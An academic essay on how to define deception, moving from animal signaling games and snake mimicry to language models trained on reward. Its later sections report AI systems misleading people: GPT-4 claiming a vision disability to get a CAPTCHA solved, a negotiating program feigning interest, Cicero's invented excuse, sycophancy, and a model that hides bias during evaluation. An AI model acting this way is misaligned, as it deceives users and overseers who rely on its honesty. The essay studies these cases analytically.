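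Not all of Artiga and Paternotte's examples support this. Deception need not change what the victim does on a given occasion, which is a problem for Birch's condition (a). But they also cite the double bluff, in which a speaker whom nobody trusts truthfully calls a road dangerous so that his listener will think it safe. This counts against requiring the signal itself to be false, but not against Skyrms's account, because for this listener the remark raises the probability that the road is safe. The lack of representations in the games also doesn't rule out a definition based on representations, since theories like that of Shea and colleagues derive content from payoffs. Artiga and Paternotte accept those theories as a useful supplement to their own account.

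They concede that every known case of mimicry benefits the mimic. If all deception is mimicry, this might seem to rule out altruistic deception, but they reply that their definition doesn't mention benefit. They expect altruistic mimicry without signals to be virtually nonexistent, because altruistic deception is rare even among signals, which they suppose evolve faster than bodies. A harder consequence for them is that organisms without representations can't be deceived, although Skyrms wanted his theory to cover bacteria. They reply that bacteria may have a minimal form of cognition and that, if not, bacterial behavior only resembles deception.

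### A fair bargain that counts as deception

Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that a signal can meet the usual conditions for deception as part of a fully cooperative arrangement. His target is what he calls functional theories, but by this he means theories that combine a misleading signal with a benefit to the sender, not the selected-function account. He treats the sender and receiver as partners who build a single channel from states of the world to acts, as engineers might design a code for two users with different needs. He converts each payoff *p* into a distortion,

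d = (p_max − p) / (p_max − p_min)

where *p*_max and *p*_min are that player's highest and lowest payoffs. In Game 1, with its terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females, payoffs run from 0 to 10, so a payoff of 8 has a distortion of 0.2.

This game has two extreme equilibria. Signaling System 1.1 favors the females, who average 10 while the males average about 8.7. The other favors the males, who average 10 while the females average about 4.7. In it, terrestrial females have their own signal, and the other two types share a signal that males respond to by going to the water. Between these extremes is a line of compromises in which neither side can gain unless the other loses. Martínez offers the midpoint, where females average 7.3 and males 9.3, as one plausible fair solution. The following pattern achieves it.

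| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often terrestrial females send it | 30% | never | 70% |
| How often amphibious females send it | never | 70% | 30% |
| How often aquatic females send it | never | always | never |
| The male's best response | land | water | beach |

When an amphibious female sends signal 3, the probability of her true type falls from 1/3 to 0.3, and that of the terrestrial type rises to 0.7. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get from an informed male, and the male gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's test she deceives him, and Martínez calculates that signal 3 also misleads him by the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules. (He counts signal 2 as deceptive as well, but its senders get exactly what an informed male would give them, so it fails the benefit clause.)

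Martínez does not dispute that misleading signals plus a benefit to the sender capture much of what we mean by deception. But he finds it awkward to describe the females as manipulating the males in an arrangement designed to be as fair as possible. The males can also manipulate the females, by withholding acts that the females want. He argues that if the equilibrium that suits the females involves manipulation, so does the one that suits the males.

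A small change to his example separates the two clauses. Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females both send signal 3 half the time, and otherwise send signals 1 and 2 respectively. The average payoffs are the same as before, but signal 3 now rules out only aquatic females. Skyrms still counts it as misinformation and deception, but by Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test it doesn't mislead. Here the problem is the misinformation clause, and their correction solves it.

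Martínez's uneven version still holds after the correction. One reason to prefer it is that it conveys only about 0.74 bits of information about the state, compared with 0.79 for the even version, and so needs less channel capacity. Here only the benefit clause could exclude signal 3, and it doesn't, because an amphibious female gains each time she sends it. The arrangement's fairness is apparent only when we consider all the signals together.

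Martínez's argument therefore affects both clauses, but only as parts of a sufficient condition for deception. It doesn't show that a sender can deceive without benefiting, because the sender of the disputed signal does benefit. The fair arrangement is also unstable because an amphibious female gets 10 from signal 3 and only 2 from signal 2, so selection would increase her use of signal 3. Martínez acknowledges that no equilibrium reaches any of the fairer compromises.

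Birch's definition excludes signal 3 in both versions. Males go to the beach partly because doing so benefits them when the females are amphibious, so the signal fails condition (b), as the shared alarm call does.

Davis (2021), replying to Martínez in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, agrees that interests influence what people communicate, but he wants to distinguish signals shaped to reflect the world from signals shaped to control other people's decisions. He imagines a public health agency that advises people against buying masks during a shortage so that doctors can have them. The advice may be efficient if considered only as a channel from states to acts. One reader answered that we can still call it deceptive because most people use the same code in ways that reward listeners for taking it at face value. Birch's idea of exploitation fits this case well because people follow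 the advice on the basis that health advice has usually protected them, when this advice protects the doctors.

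## Where benefit and selected function give different verdicts

For most animal signals, it makes little difference whether we define deception by the sender's benefit or by a selected function to mislead. Birch uses the example of the fork-tailed drongo, a bird that scares meerkats away from their prey with false alarm calls and then takes the food. Drongos benefit from these calls now, and the benefit to earlier drongos presumably explains why the calls exist. Because selection can give a signal the function of misleading only if misleading benefited someone, the two definitions may seem equivalent.

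The sender's current benefit predicts which signals will spread, while a signal's function depends on past selection and explains why animals send it. The two definitions can therefore classify a misleading signal differently if it benefits the sender but has no history of selection, or if it was selected because it misled receivers but no longer benefits the sender. They can also differ on a signal that has always benefited the sender, but not because of the receiver's mistake.

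### A mutant's first false alarm

In the alarm game, a caller gets a payoff of 3 for a false alarm that works and 2 for keeping quiet. Suppose every bird calls only when a predator is near, until a mutation makes one in a hundred call all the time. The mutants' false alarms work immediately, because listeners have good reason to trust the call.

McWhirter's definition counts these calls as deceptive from the start. He replaces Skyrms's misinformation with misuse, which depends on how a sender's use of a signal compares with the population's. According to Fallis and Lewis, a sender misuses a signal in a given state if that state is more probable given the signal from this sender than given the signal from an average one, and some other state is less probable. The probability that no predator is near is about 0.04 after a call from an average bird, but 0.8 after a call from a mutant, which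 always calls and so conveys no information about predators. The mutant therefore misuses the call, and since it gains and the listener loses, it deceives. A biologist could reach this verdict from data on the current population, without asking where the mutants came from.

Artiga and Paternotte liken such a mutation to a collective error and think that the origin matters. They point out that McWhirter himself takes history into account when he holds that deception stops once receivers have learned how senders use a signal. By the same reasoning, they argue, deception should start only when senders have "learned" to misinform. They say McWhirter's definition is forward-looking at best, whereas unintentional deception depends on the past.

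The objection doesn't depend on the word "error", which is odd for birds that haven't mistaken anything for a predator. The benefit requirement was meant to exclude misleading signals that occur by accident, and a signal that arises from a mutation occurs by accident.

Benefit and selected function give different verdicts only briefly if false alarms work well. If the payoffs are numbers of offspring, an honest caller averages 1.8 and a mutant 2.6, so the mutants' share rises from 1% to about 1.4% in one generation and to just over 2% in the next. About half of the false callers then exist only because earlier false alarms worked, and they can begin to count as deceivers on the functional account. A mutant that gave false alarms in only a tenth of safe moments would average 1.88, and its share would take about 16 generations to double. The functional account does not specify when in those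 generations the deception begins.

Defining deception by misuse also has problems. Once every bird uses the call in the same way, nobody misuses it, however much it misleads. Fallis and Lewis also describe misuse that misleads nobody. Suppose that a population's signal changes the probabilities of three states from a third each to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and that a rogue sender uses it only in the first two states. When the rogue sends it in the first state, the receiver's probabilities become more accurate. It still counts as misuse, because the signal is a better guide to the truth when it comes from the rogue. Birch similarly objects that a sender may depart from normal usage because it has found a way to tell receivers more. McWhirter excludes many of these cases only by also requiring that the receiver lose.

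### Whether arms races leave enough time

Artiga and Paternotte also face the opposite objection, that deceptive traits may not last long enough to acquire functions. Receivers evolve ways to detect deceivers, and deceivers evolve ways to avoid detection, so deceptive traits may always be changing. Godfrey-Smith's view encourages this worry, because he thinks a deceptive use of a signal, if common enough, would undermine the signal.

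Artiga and Paternotte reply that a trait can be an adaptation without being stable or universal. Some male scorpion flies imitate females, receive the insects that other males offer as courtship gifts, and then give them to real females. The imitation hasn't spread to all males, but it is still considered an adaptation. A society in which everyone lied might collapse, yet every human society seems to have contained some lying. Since the modern-history theory requires only recent selection, a short-lived trick can have a function.

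The alarm game suggests a stronger reply. If listeners respond as well as they can, mutants that always call grow from 1% of the population to about 64% in 14 generations. Listeners then do better to ignore the call, since more than 62.5% of safe moments bring a false alarm. But by then nearly all the false callers exist because listeners responded to earlier false alarms. Listeners have reason to change only once false alarms are common, and false alarms become common because selection favors them. The function has therefore usually formed before the defenses appear. An exception would be a trick so harmful to its victims that even a few cases select for a defense.

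Each later move in an arms race may begin with a new mutation, such as one that makes an imitation more exact. The mutated trait need not lose its selected function. A slightly better imitation still belongs to a trait that selection has favored for misleading, just as a slightly altered heart still has the function of pumping.

### Kingsnakes without coral snakes

A relic is a misleading signal that once benefited its sender but no longer does. The best-studied candidates come from Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species resembles a dangerous one and predators avoid both. The scarlet kingsnake of the southeastern United States has red, yellow and black rings like those of the venomous eastern coral snake. In theory, the resemblance protects it only where coral snakes live, because predators elsewhere have no reason to avoid the pattern.

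Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig, in *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model*, tested this with plasticine replicas of two harmless ringed species. The team made 1,200 life-size models, according to Scientific American's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*. Wild predators avoided the ringed replicas in areas with coral snakes but not in areas without them.

Yet many mimics live where their model does not. Pfennig and Mullen (2010), in *Mimics without models*, report that scarlet kingsnakes range up to 650 kilometers beyond eastern coral snakes, and that about 60% of the kingsnakes' range has no coral snakes. In their informal survey of 12 mimic-model pairs among North American snakes and butterflies, the mimic's range extended beyond the model's in 10.

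Selection in these areas tends to remove the resemblance. Pfennig and Mullen describe a later experiment in which predators outside the coral snakes' range attacked ringed replicas more often than plain ones. This makes sense if the bright rings catch a predator's eye without frightening it. The kingsnakes probably spread into this region within the last 10,000 years. *Selection overrides gene flow to break down maladaptive mimicry* (Pfennig and Harper 2008), which Pfennig and Mullen also summarize, found that selection had eroded the ringed pattern there, even though snakes from the south kept bringing in the genes for it.

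Selection did the opposite in the Sandhills of North Carolina, where nobody has collected a coral snake since 1960. In *Rapid evolution of mimicry following local model extinction*, Akcali and Pfennig (2014) measured the proportions of red and black on 27 kingsnakes collected there between the 1970s and the 2010s and compared them with five coral snakes from the same area. Over four decades the kingsnakes came to resemble the coral snakes more closely and varied less. Akcali and Pfennig found no significant change in kingsnakes from the Florida panhandle, where coral snakes are still common, or in Sandhills corn snakes, which don't mimic coral snakes.

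Akcali and Pfennig attribute this to the unequal risks of a predator's two possible mistakes. A predator that mistakes a kingsnake for a coral snake misses a meal, but one that mistakes a coral snake for a kingsnake may die. Coral snakes were always rare in the Sandhills, so predators there were willing to attack poor imitations and avoided only good ones. Few generations of predators have passed since the coral snakes disappeared, so predators there still avoid good imitations. Akcali and Pfennig call this "evolutionary momentum" and expect the mimicry to break down eventually. The evidence is modest because they had only three kingsnakes from each of two decades and no usable sample from before 1960. A few coral snakes may also survive unseen.

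Both definitions count the Sandhills kingsnakes' pattern as deceptive, because it still fools predators and benefits the snakes even though their model is gone. When a predator attacks a northern kingsnake, neither definition counts the pattern as deceiving that predator, because it has not been fooled. Artiga and Paternotte require that deception succeed, and those who require a benefit also require that the signal mislead.

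A northern kingsnake that does fool a predator is a better test. Pfennig and Mullen mention a proposal that some predatory birds migrate between areas with and without coral snakes. Suppose one of these birds passes up a ringed kingsnake in the north. The snake gains on that occasion, as Skyrms's test requires. But averaged over all encounters with predators there, the ringed pattern does worse than a plain one, so it fails a test that requires a gain over the average. The pattern still has the function of misleading, because kingsnakes have rings as a result of past predators' mistakes, and genes for rings keep flowing north from southern snakes whose rings still fool predators. If the two populations lost contact, the northern pattern would lose this function once those mistakes no longer counted as recent. By then selection might have removed most of the rings.

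The alarm game allows a simpler case. Suppose food becomes so plentiful that a false caller gets no more than a quiet bird, and calling uses a little energy. Listeners still flee, because real alarms save their lives, and for some generations the descendants of successful thieves keep giving false alarms. These calls now leave the caller slightly worse off, so neither test based on present payoffs counts them as deceptive. This verdict is wrong by the benefit clause's own purpose, which is to exclude accidental errors, because the birds call only as a result of such errors having fed their ancestors. A defender of the clause could count past benefits too, and Fallis and Lewis already allow that a signal's history can matter. But a past benefit from misleading that explains a present signal is very nearly what Artiga and Paternotte mean by a function.

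### Misleading others or making them flee

An animal that steals food by giving a false alarm succeeds because the others leave, whatever they believe. A critic could therefore say that selection favored the call because it made listeners flee, and that misleading them was a by-product, as the thump of a heart is a by-product of pumping blood.

Philosophers of biology distinguish selection *of* a trait from selection *for* one of its effects. Thumping hearts were selected, but they were selected only for pumping, because a silent heart that pumped would have served its owner equally well. To find out which effect selection favored, we imagine each effect occurring without the others and ask which one the benefit depends on.

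We can ask whether a misleading signal would still benefit the sender if the receiver knew the truth. Listeners that knew there was no predator would go on feeding, and the false caller would get 2 instead of 3. The call makes them flee only by misleading them, so selection has favored it for misleading them as a way to get food. Now suppose the call is so loud that it hurts. Listeners would leave even if they knew they were safe, and the caller would still get the food. Selection would then have favored the call for driving others away, and any false impression of danger would be a by-product.

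The replica experiments come close to carrying out this test on snakes. Pfennig and Mullen list several ways in which a harmless snake could benefit from rings without being mistaken for a coral snake. The rings might break up its outline, or blur into a single color as it moves and make it look motionless. If those effects explained the pattern, it should also protect snakes where there are no coral snakes, but in the experiments it didn't, and predators there did not treat the rings as a warning. Plasticine replicas can't show whether rings help a snake find a mate or keep warm, but evidence from a wider range of species also favors mimicry. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, combined data on the distribution, coloring and ancestry of all New World snakes, and concluded that coral snakes predict when harmless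 species evolve such colors.

The test can also show that a supposed deceiver is honest. Viceroy butterflies contain toxins of their own, as Pfennig and Mullen report, although biologists once treated them as classic harmless mimics of the monarch. A bird that recognized a viceroy would still have reason to leave it alone, so the resemblance doesn't benefit viceroys by making birds mistake edible prey for toxic prey.

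This test uses the same baseline as Skyrms's definition, and a signal can pass it even while selection is removing that signal, as in System 2.1. We should therefore first establish that selection has sustained a signal, and only then use the informed receiver to investigate why.

Used this way, the test also counts against one of Fallis and Lewis's own examples. In System 3.2, selection favors the signal that lets an amphibious female pass as terrestrial, although she would do better if the male knew her type. She uses the signal because she can't tell him her type, and his mistake results from that limitation. On the functional account, then, selection favored her signal because it gets her onto land, and she doesn't deceive him.

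One weakness of the test is that a sender can gain from a receiver's ignorance without gaining from his error. For example, an honest alarm call brings the caller nothing if the listeners have already seen the hawk. The amphibious female in System 1.2 is a harder case, because her signal does mislead the male and an informed male would give her less.

A second comparison, with a receiver that is uninformed but not misled, separates these cases. A listener that hears no call puts the probability of a predator at 0.2. It expects a payoff of 0.6 from feeding and 0 from fleeing, so it stays, and the would-be thief gets only 2. The thief needs the listener to be wrong, whereas the female in System 1.2 only needs the male to be unsure, as he also is in System 1.1.

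### Verdicts on six signals

The table applies the definitions to signals that animals send without intending to mislead, because an intention can give a lie its function immediately. The exploitation column uses Birch's definition, which also requires past selection. The relic is the thief's false alarm after food has become plentiful. The indifferent signal is the misleading one in System 1.2, which Fallis and Lewis count as deceptive.

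| | Gain on one occasion | Gain over the average | Selected function to mislead | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake that costs the caller its meal | no | no | no | no |
| Lucky mistake that happens to clear the food | yes, unless the gain must be systematic | no, if such mistakes usually cost the caller | no | no |
| New mutant's first false alarms | yes | yes | not yet | not yet |
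| Relic that still fools listeners but no longer pays | no | no | yes, while the past gains count as recent | yes, on the same condition |
| Costly misleading call that saves the caller's relatives | only if relatives' gains count | only if relatives' gains count | yes, if selection favored it for misleading | yes, if the listeners' response exists because it pays in another situation |
| Indifferent signal | yes (10 against 2) | no (10 against 10) | no, unless misleading once paid | no |

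## What benefit means for a model trained on reward

A firefly benefits from eating, but a language model doesn't eat or reproduce, so it is less clear what could benefit it. We have to settle this before we can judge whether a model meets a definition of deception that requires the sender to benefit.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applies Searcy and Nowicki's definition from biology to AI systems that act only by producing text. On this version, a system deceives a person if the person registers a signal from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and the response would be appropriate under some condition that doesn't hold. The paper's one change is to count withholding a signal as a signal. Searcy and Nowicki left this out because biologists mostly study signaling where nobody expects cooperation, such as fights and mate choice, but people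 want AI systems to cooperate with them.

Kenton and colleagues keep the benefit clause to separate deception from error, so an untrue statement that doesn't benefit the system is a mistake. They want this distinction because mistakes have many causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate them all. But developers decide what benefits the system, so they may be able to remove the incentive to deceive. Kenton and colleagues also think the clause is easier to apply to AI than to animals, whose evolutionary fitness is hard to measure. They don't require the deceived person to lose anything, so white lies count as deception.

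They suggest two ways to define the benefit. The first uses the objective that developers train the system on, so the system benefits when its loss is lower or its reward is higher. Loss measures how far the system's outputs are from the correct ones, and training reduces it. Reward is a score for an output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The second uses the objective that the system seems to have acquired, which people infer from its behavior in situations unlike its training. Researchers call this a mesa-objective, and it may differ from the training objective.

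Lower loss doesn't fit the rest of their definition well, because the definition requires that the person's *response* benefit the system. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and its loss depends only on how well it predicts that text, whether or not anyone reads or believes its predictions. A model that repeats a common misconception because its training text is full of it has a lower loss, but it gains nothing from people believing the misconception. Reward, however, can depend on belief, since a human rater who believes a false answer may give it a higher score.

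### Two later definitions

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, also start from animal signaling. In their survey, a signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action brings the signaler an "actual or potential" gain, which may be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
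- The receiver's belief is out of line with the signaler's own belief, even if it happens to be true.

The gain condition excludes very little. An invented citation might impress a user, who might then come back, which would be a potential, long-term and indirect gain. The condition about the signaler's belief excludes most honest mistakes by itself, because a model that passes on its own mistake leaves the user believing what the model believes. But this works only if the model has beliefs, and Chen and colleagues wanted a definition that doesn't presuppose mental states.

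Chen and colleagues treat the invented citation separately. If a fabrication happens to please a user, they call it an incidentally beneficial error. They count it as deception only if the model produces the falsehood more often when the benefit is greater, the falsehood recurs in similar contexts and strengthens over time, and it measurably affects what the receiver believes and does. They want these tests to pick out learned or optimized behavior, which is very close to requiring a selected function. The requirement that the behavior strengthen over time can't apply to a model that has stopped learning.

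*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to accomplish "some outcome other than the truth", which doesn't have to benefit the sender. The 2023 preprint gives winning games, pleasing users and imitating text as examples of such outcomes. According to the preprint, the definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals, only that the false beliefs be systematically related to some outcome involved in the system's training or functioning.

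This definition covers a system that misleads users for their own comfort, which a benefit clause might miss. But it is too broad if imitating text counts as an outcome other than truth. Developers don't train language models on truth alone, so one can trace almost any regular error to some other outcome. One of the preprint's examples is the claim that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. A model that picked this up from its training text is wrong but isn't cheating, like a student who learned it from a bad textbook. The preprint's wording could exclude this case, because it requires the false beliefs to be a means to the outcome, and a model imitates text equally well whether or not anyone believes the result. But then imitation would not count as deception, and Park and colleagues want it to.

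### Who gains, and when

"Benefit" could mean at least five things for a language model.

| Benefit | Who gains | When | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | nobody, strictly; the tendency to give the answer grows | during training | taken literally, everything a deployed model says |
| The model's own objective | the model, if it has an objective | at any time | falsehoods that don't serve the objective, and every falsehood from a model without one |
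| A goal in the prompt | usually whoever wrote the prompt | during the conversation | falsehoods that serve no goal in the prompt |
| Continued use | the model, in that people go on running it | after the conversation | errors that drive users away |
| The developer's profit | the company | after the conversation | errors that cost the company money |

Training reward works well as a measure of benefit in some cases. Park and colleagues describe a negotiating program from Meta that feigned interest in items it had no use for, so that it could later give them up and appear to compromise. The strategy worked only if the other side was wrong about which items were valuable to the program, so any reward from it depended on that mistake.

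But a deployed model usually receives no reward, because developers finish training it and fix its weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) before release. If benefit means reward received, the negotiating program could deceive people only during training, even if it feigned interest in the same way afterward. A defender of the clause could instead count as the benefit the score that a deployed answer *would* have received. That brings back the problem of the lucky mistake, since a model with no information on a topic may invent a reference that a rater would have liked. One hypothetical score can't distinguish such a mistake from a trained habit of inventing references.

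The model's own objective avoids this difficulty, because a model can have an objective after training. But the reasoning is circular if someone sees a model agree with users' mistakes, infers that its objective is to please users, and concludes that agreeing benefits the model. Almost any falsehood would count as beneficial by this reasoning. The evidence for the objective therefore has to come from other behavior, and it may still fit several objectives. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) make this point about AI systems that learn from reward in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Researchers have proposed quite different motivations for such systems, and a system with any one of them would behave in ways that the training favors.

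A goal in the prompt is easier to identify. In a test described by Park and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It told a human worker that it was a person with a vision disability, and the worker solved the puzzle. The lie clearly served the goal, but it is harder to say what GPT-4 gained. The people who set the task got what they had asked for, and the model was unchanged. We can call completing the task a benefit to the model if we treat the instruction as its temporary objective. The same false sentence could then be deception under one prompt and an error under another.

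Chen and colleagues mention continued use and good evaluations as benefits. In their example, a model claims to be fair when people evaluate it but shows bias after release. They count this as deception if the claim leads people to trust or deploy the model. Being used is not obviously good for a program, but it can explain why the program is still around. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot and releases the one that flatters users, because 62% of users return to it, compared with 60% for the other. Flattery has then helped that version survive. The version's other features, including errors that had no influence on the users' choice, have survived only as by-products.

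The developer's profit is the weakest candidate for the benefit. If a clerk miscounts the change in the shop's favor, the shop is richer, but nobody has cheated the customer. Likewise, a company's profit from a model's false answer can explain the answer only if the profit affects what the company trains the model to do or which model it keeps. If a company trains a model to mislead its customers, the company is deceiving them, and the company's intention gives the model's answers their function. Kenton and colleagues leave such cases out because they are concerned with deception that no human intended.

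### Reward as selection

Training reward is easier to understand as a cause of the model's behavior than as something the model receives. Suppose that a model answers a certain question misleadingly half the time and honestly half the time. Raters, who can't tell that the misleading answer is misleading, give it a reward of 0.6 and the honest answer 0.4. A simple training rule multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability of the misleading answer is

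0.5 e^0.6 / (0.5 e^0.6 + 0.5 e^0.4) = 1.822 / (1.822 + 1.492) ≈ 0.55

If the two answers had earned the same reward, the probability of the misleading answer would have stayed at 0.5. If the honest answer had earned 0.8, that probability would have fallen to 0.45, even though the misleading answer still earned 0.6. The update depends only on the difference between the rewards, so this rule corresponds to defining benefit as a gain over the average. With the original rewards, the probability of the misleading answer reaches about 0.88 after ten updates and 0.99 after 23.

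This rule has the same form as the generation-by-generation version of the replicator dynamics, which multiplies each share by its payoff relative to the average, if the payoff is the *exponential* of the reward. If the payoff were the reward itself, the probability of the misleading answer would go from 0.5 to 0.6 in one step. In the continuous version, the probability *p* of an answer with reward *r* grows at the rate *p*(*r* − *r̄*), where *r̄* is the current average reward. One training update has the same effect as running the continuous version for one unit of time if the rewards stay fixed. If they change during that time, perhaps because raters start checking answers that have become common, the match is only approximate, and it improves as the steps get smaller.

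Developers usually train a model by adjusting its weights in small steps in the direction that raises the average reward, a method called policy gradient. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number for each of the two answers, and the answers' probabilities are the exponentials of these numbers, rescaled to sum to 1. The misleading answer's probability, *p*, then grows at a rate of 2*p*²(1 − *p*)² times the difference in reward, compared with *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference under the replicator dynamics. The direction of change is the same, and equal rewards still change nothing, but rare answers spread much more slowly, by a factor of about 50 when the probability is 1%. A variant called the natural policy gradient removes the discrepancy in this simple case.

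Developers also often penalize a model for moving far from where it started. With the usual penalty, training that runs to completion multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, the misleading answer ends with a probability of 0.55 if *β* is 1 and 0.88 if *β* is 0.1. So this kind of training can favor a misleading answer and still stop well before the honest one disappears, unlike natural selection in a simple model.

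The analogy is looser for a real network, which uses the same weights to answer every question instead of a separate urn for each state, as in Skyrms's model. If raters reward a falsely reassuring answer about one illness, the update may also make the model more reassuring about other illnesses, even though nobody has rewarded those answers.

### The case for selected function

Reward changes a model's answers much as reproductive success changes a firefly's flashes, so one could read the benefit clause as requiring a selected function. On that reading, a model's misleading answer would be deceptive if training strengthened the tendency to give it because similar answers had misled whoever scored them.

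In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that trained systems can have functions. He follows Nicholas Shea, who holds that natural selection and learning from feedback can both give a feature a function, since in both cases the feature persists because of its effects. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, because natural selection changes how common traits are in a population, whereas learning changes a single system. But both can build up complex adaptations, and both lead to systems that reliably bring about particular outcomes.

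Butlin distinguishes functions from goals, and holds that a system has goals only if its training was sensitive to how its outputs affect what it can achieve later. A program that learned to play video games by maximizing its score has goals in this sense. An image classifier doesn't, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A system that solves a bandit problem generally doesn't either. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, and its choices don't change the situation.

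The example with two answers is a bandit problem, so on Butlin's view its updates can give the misleading answer a function without giving the model a goal. Such a function is enough for Artiga and Paternotte's definition. Suppose a program chooses headlines for a news site, and 6% of readers click a misleading headline while 4% click an accurate one. The extra readers click only because they are fooled. The program learns to show the misleading headline, and this behavior has the function of misleading readers, although the program has no goals that their clicks could serve.

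Selected function also removes the difficulty about deployed models. Butlin argues that a system that learned from reward is still an agent after its developers stop training it, because its outputs still result from the same history. The same should hold for functions. A model's false answer can keep its function when no one is scoring it, just as a firefly's flash keeps its function on a night when she catches no prey.

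The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward is generally not what a trained agent pursues. Training strengthens whatever processes in the network led to a rewarded output, and those processes need not be about reward. Evolution likewise favored animals that left many descendants, but most animals have no concept of descendants. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reward-trained systems do pursue reward. If Turner is right, it is a mistake to think of training reward as good for the model, and the benefit clause loses its most obvious meaning. The selected function is unaffected, because it depends only on what the reward did to the model, not on what the model pursues.

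Developers can also investigate such functions more directly than biologists can, since they can tell raters the truth and have them score the same answers again. Suppose raters give a confident answer 0.7 and a hedged one 0.5, but lower these scores to 0.1 and 0.3 if they notice an error. If they notice a quarter of the errors, a confident wrong answer earns 0.55 on average and a hedged one 0.45, so training favors confident falsehoods. If they notice half the errors, the averages are equal, and if they notice all of them, the hedged answer earns 0.2 more. Confident falsehoods therefore have an advantage because raters miss errors.

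Even if a model was rewarded for misleading answers, that doesn't show it has a habit whose function is to mislead. If it sounds confident about everything, training may have favored the tone mainly because raters liked it in true answers. The confident falsehoods would then be a side effect, like the false alarms of a bird that startles easily. The evidence for deception would be stronger if the model sounded more confident when it was likely to be wrong.

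Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. A sycophantic answer doesn't cause the rater's mistake, which was there already. But Artiga and Paternotte's original definition of deception also covers behavior whose function is to keep someone from acquiring a piece of information. A sycophantic answer meets this condition if it received more reward than a correction only because the rater never learned the truth.

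A model's training history may even bear on whether its internal states can be true or false. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) propose that certain language models, particularly those adjusted using human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. If so, we could ask whether a model's false answer matches what its internal states represent, which would help to distinguish a misinformed model from one that misreports. The definition of deception doesn't depend on this proposal, however, because an English sentence can mislead its reader whatever the model's states represent.

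### The case against

Defining deception by selected function works poorly when a model misleads someone in a way it hasn't practiced. Nothing suggests that raters had rewarded GPT-4 for claiming a vision disability. An intention to mislead could give the lie the function of misleading, but functional definitions were supposed to let us avoid attributing intentions to GPT-4. The function could instead belong to a more general habit, such as saying whatever gets a task done. But honest successes probably explain most of that habit, so its function would be to complete tasks, and misleading people would be a side effect. The claim about the disability would then not be deceptive, which is hard to believe.

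To show how a model might come to act in this way, Butlin imagines a chatbot that can predict how a user would respond to each possible reply and evaluate where the conversation would go. It could choose a false reply because it predicted that the user would believe it. That prediction would explain the reply even if no similar reply had ever succeeded, although Butlin would still require the chatbot to have learned to choose replies this way. The benefit clause fits this case better if it refers to the model's own objective or to the goal in the prompt.

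Park and colleagues go further and attribute goals to such systems. In an appendix to the preprint, they argue that we explain human behavior by beliefs and goals because these explanations work, and that they work for language models too. On this view, GPT-4's goal was to trick someone into filling in the CAPTCHA. Many philosophers would accept the success of such explanations as evidence that the goal exists, but others require internal representations of a particular kind. If Park and colleagues are right, the goal could give the lie its function, as an intention does for a human lie. The functional account would then cover the case, but it would depend on a claim about the model's mind.

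A second difficulty is that a language model learns to produce much of its output by predicting text, before anyone rewards its answers. The resulting features have the function of predicting text, so the functional account treats the claim about knuckles as an error, which seems right. Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, is a less clear case. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by building trust. But people who give this excuse are often telling the truth. If Cicero merely reproduced something human players say, the message isn't explained by anyone having been misled in the past, so it wasn't deceptive on the functional account.

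Training text contains scams and propaganda, which people wrote to mislead and kept using because they worked. When a model reproduces one of these, the words exist partly because they misled earlier readers, but the model tends to produce them because it was trained to predict text. Whether its output inherits the function of misleading depends on whether we look at the wording's history or the history of the model's tendency to produce it.

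Training one model to imitate another raises the same issue more sharply. Butlin denies that a system that learns to imitate a reward-trained one is an agent, because rewards shaped only the data it learned from. Suppose a developer trains a second model to imitate one that has learned to mislead raters. No rater has scored the second model, and its training favored whatever matched the first model's answers. On a strict reading of the benefit requirement, the first model deceives but the second only makes mistakes, even though their answers are identical.

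Defenders of selected function should reject this reading. Firefly flashes are also copied, through genes. The second model's false answers can inherit their function from the first model's in the same way, because the raters' mistakes still explain why the second model gives them. A drawback is that the relevant history of a model's answers may run through several other models.

A model's training history is also a poor guide to what it will do next. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, warns that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results after release, depending on what motivated it. Two models might both learn to flatter raters, but one might do so only in conversations like those in its training, while the other might mislead anyone whose approval it could win. Their false answers would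 have the same selected function, so deciding which model to trust would require learning about their objectives.

Kenton and colleagues want to remove the cause of deception, and the training history is more useful for that purpose. If training favored a false answer because raters missed the error, developers can give raters better information or stop rewarding the answer. If the answer results from a goal in the prompt, there may be no particular reward to correct. But people outside the company rarely have access to training records. They can more easily change the prompt and test whether the model misleads more often when a falsehood would serve the prompt's goal. This test can show that the misleading depends on a present benefit, but not whether raters' past mistakes produced it.

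## Experiments on whether models mislead because it pays

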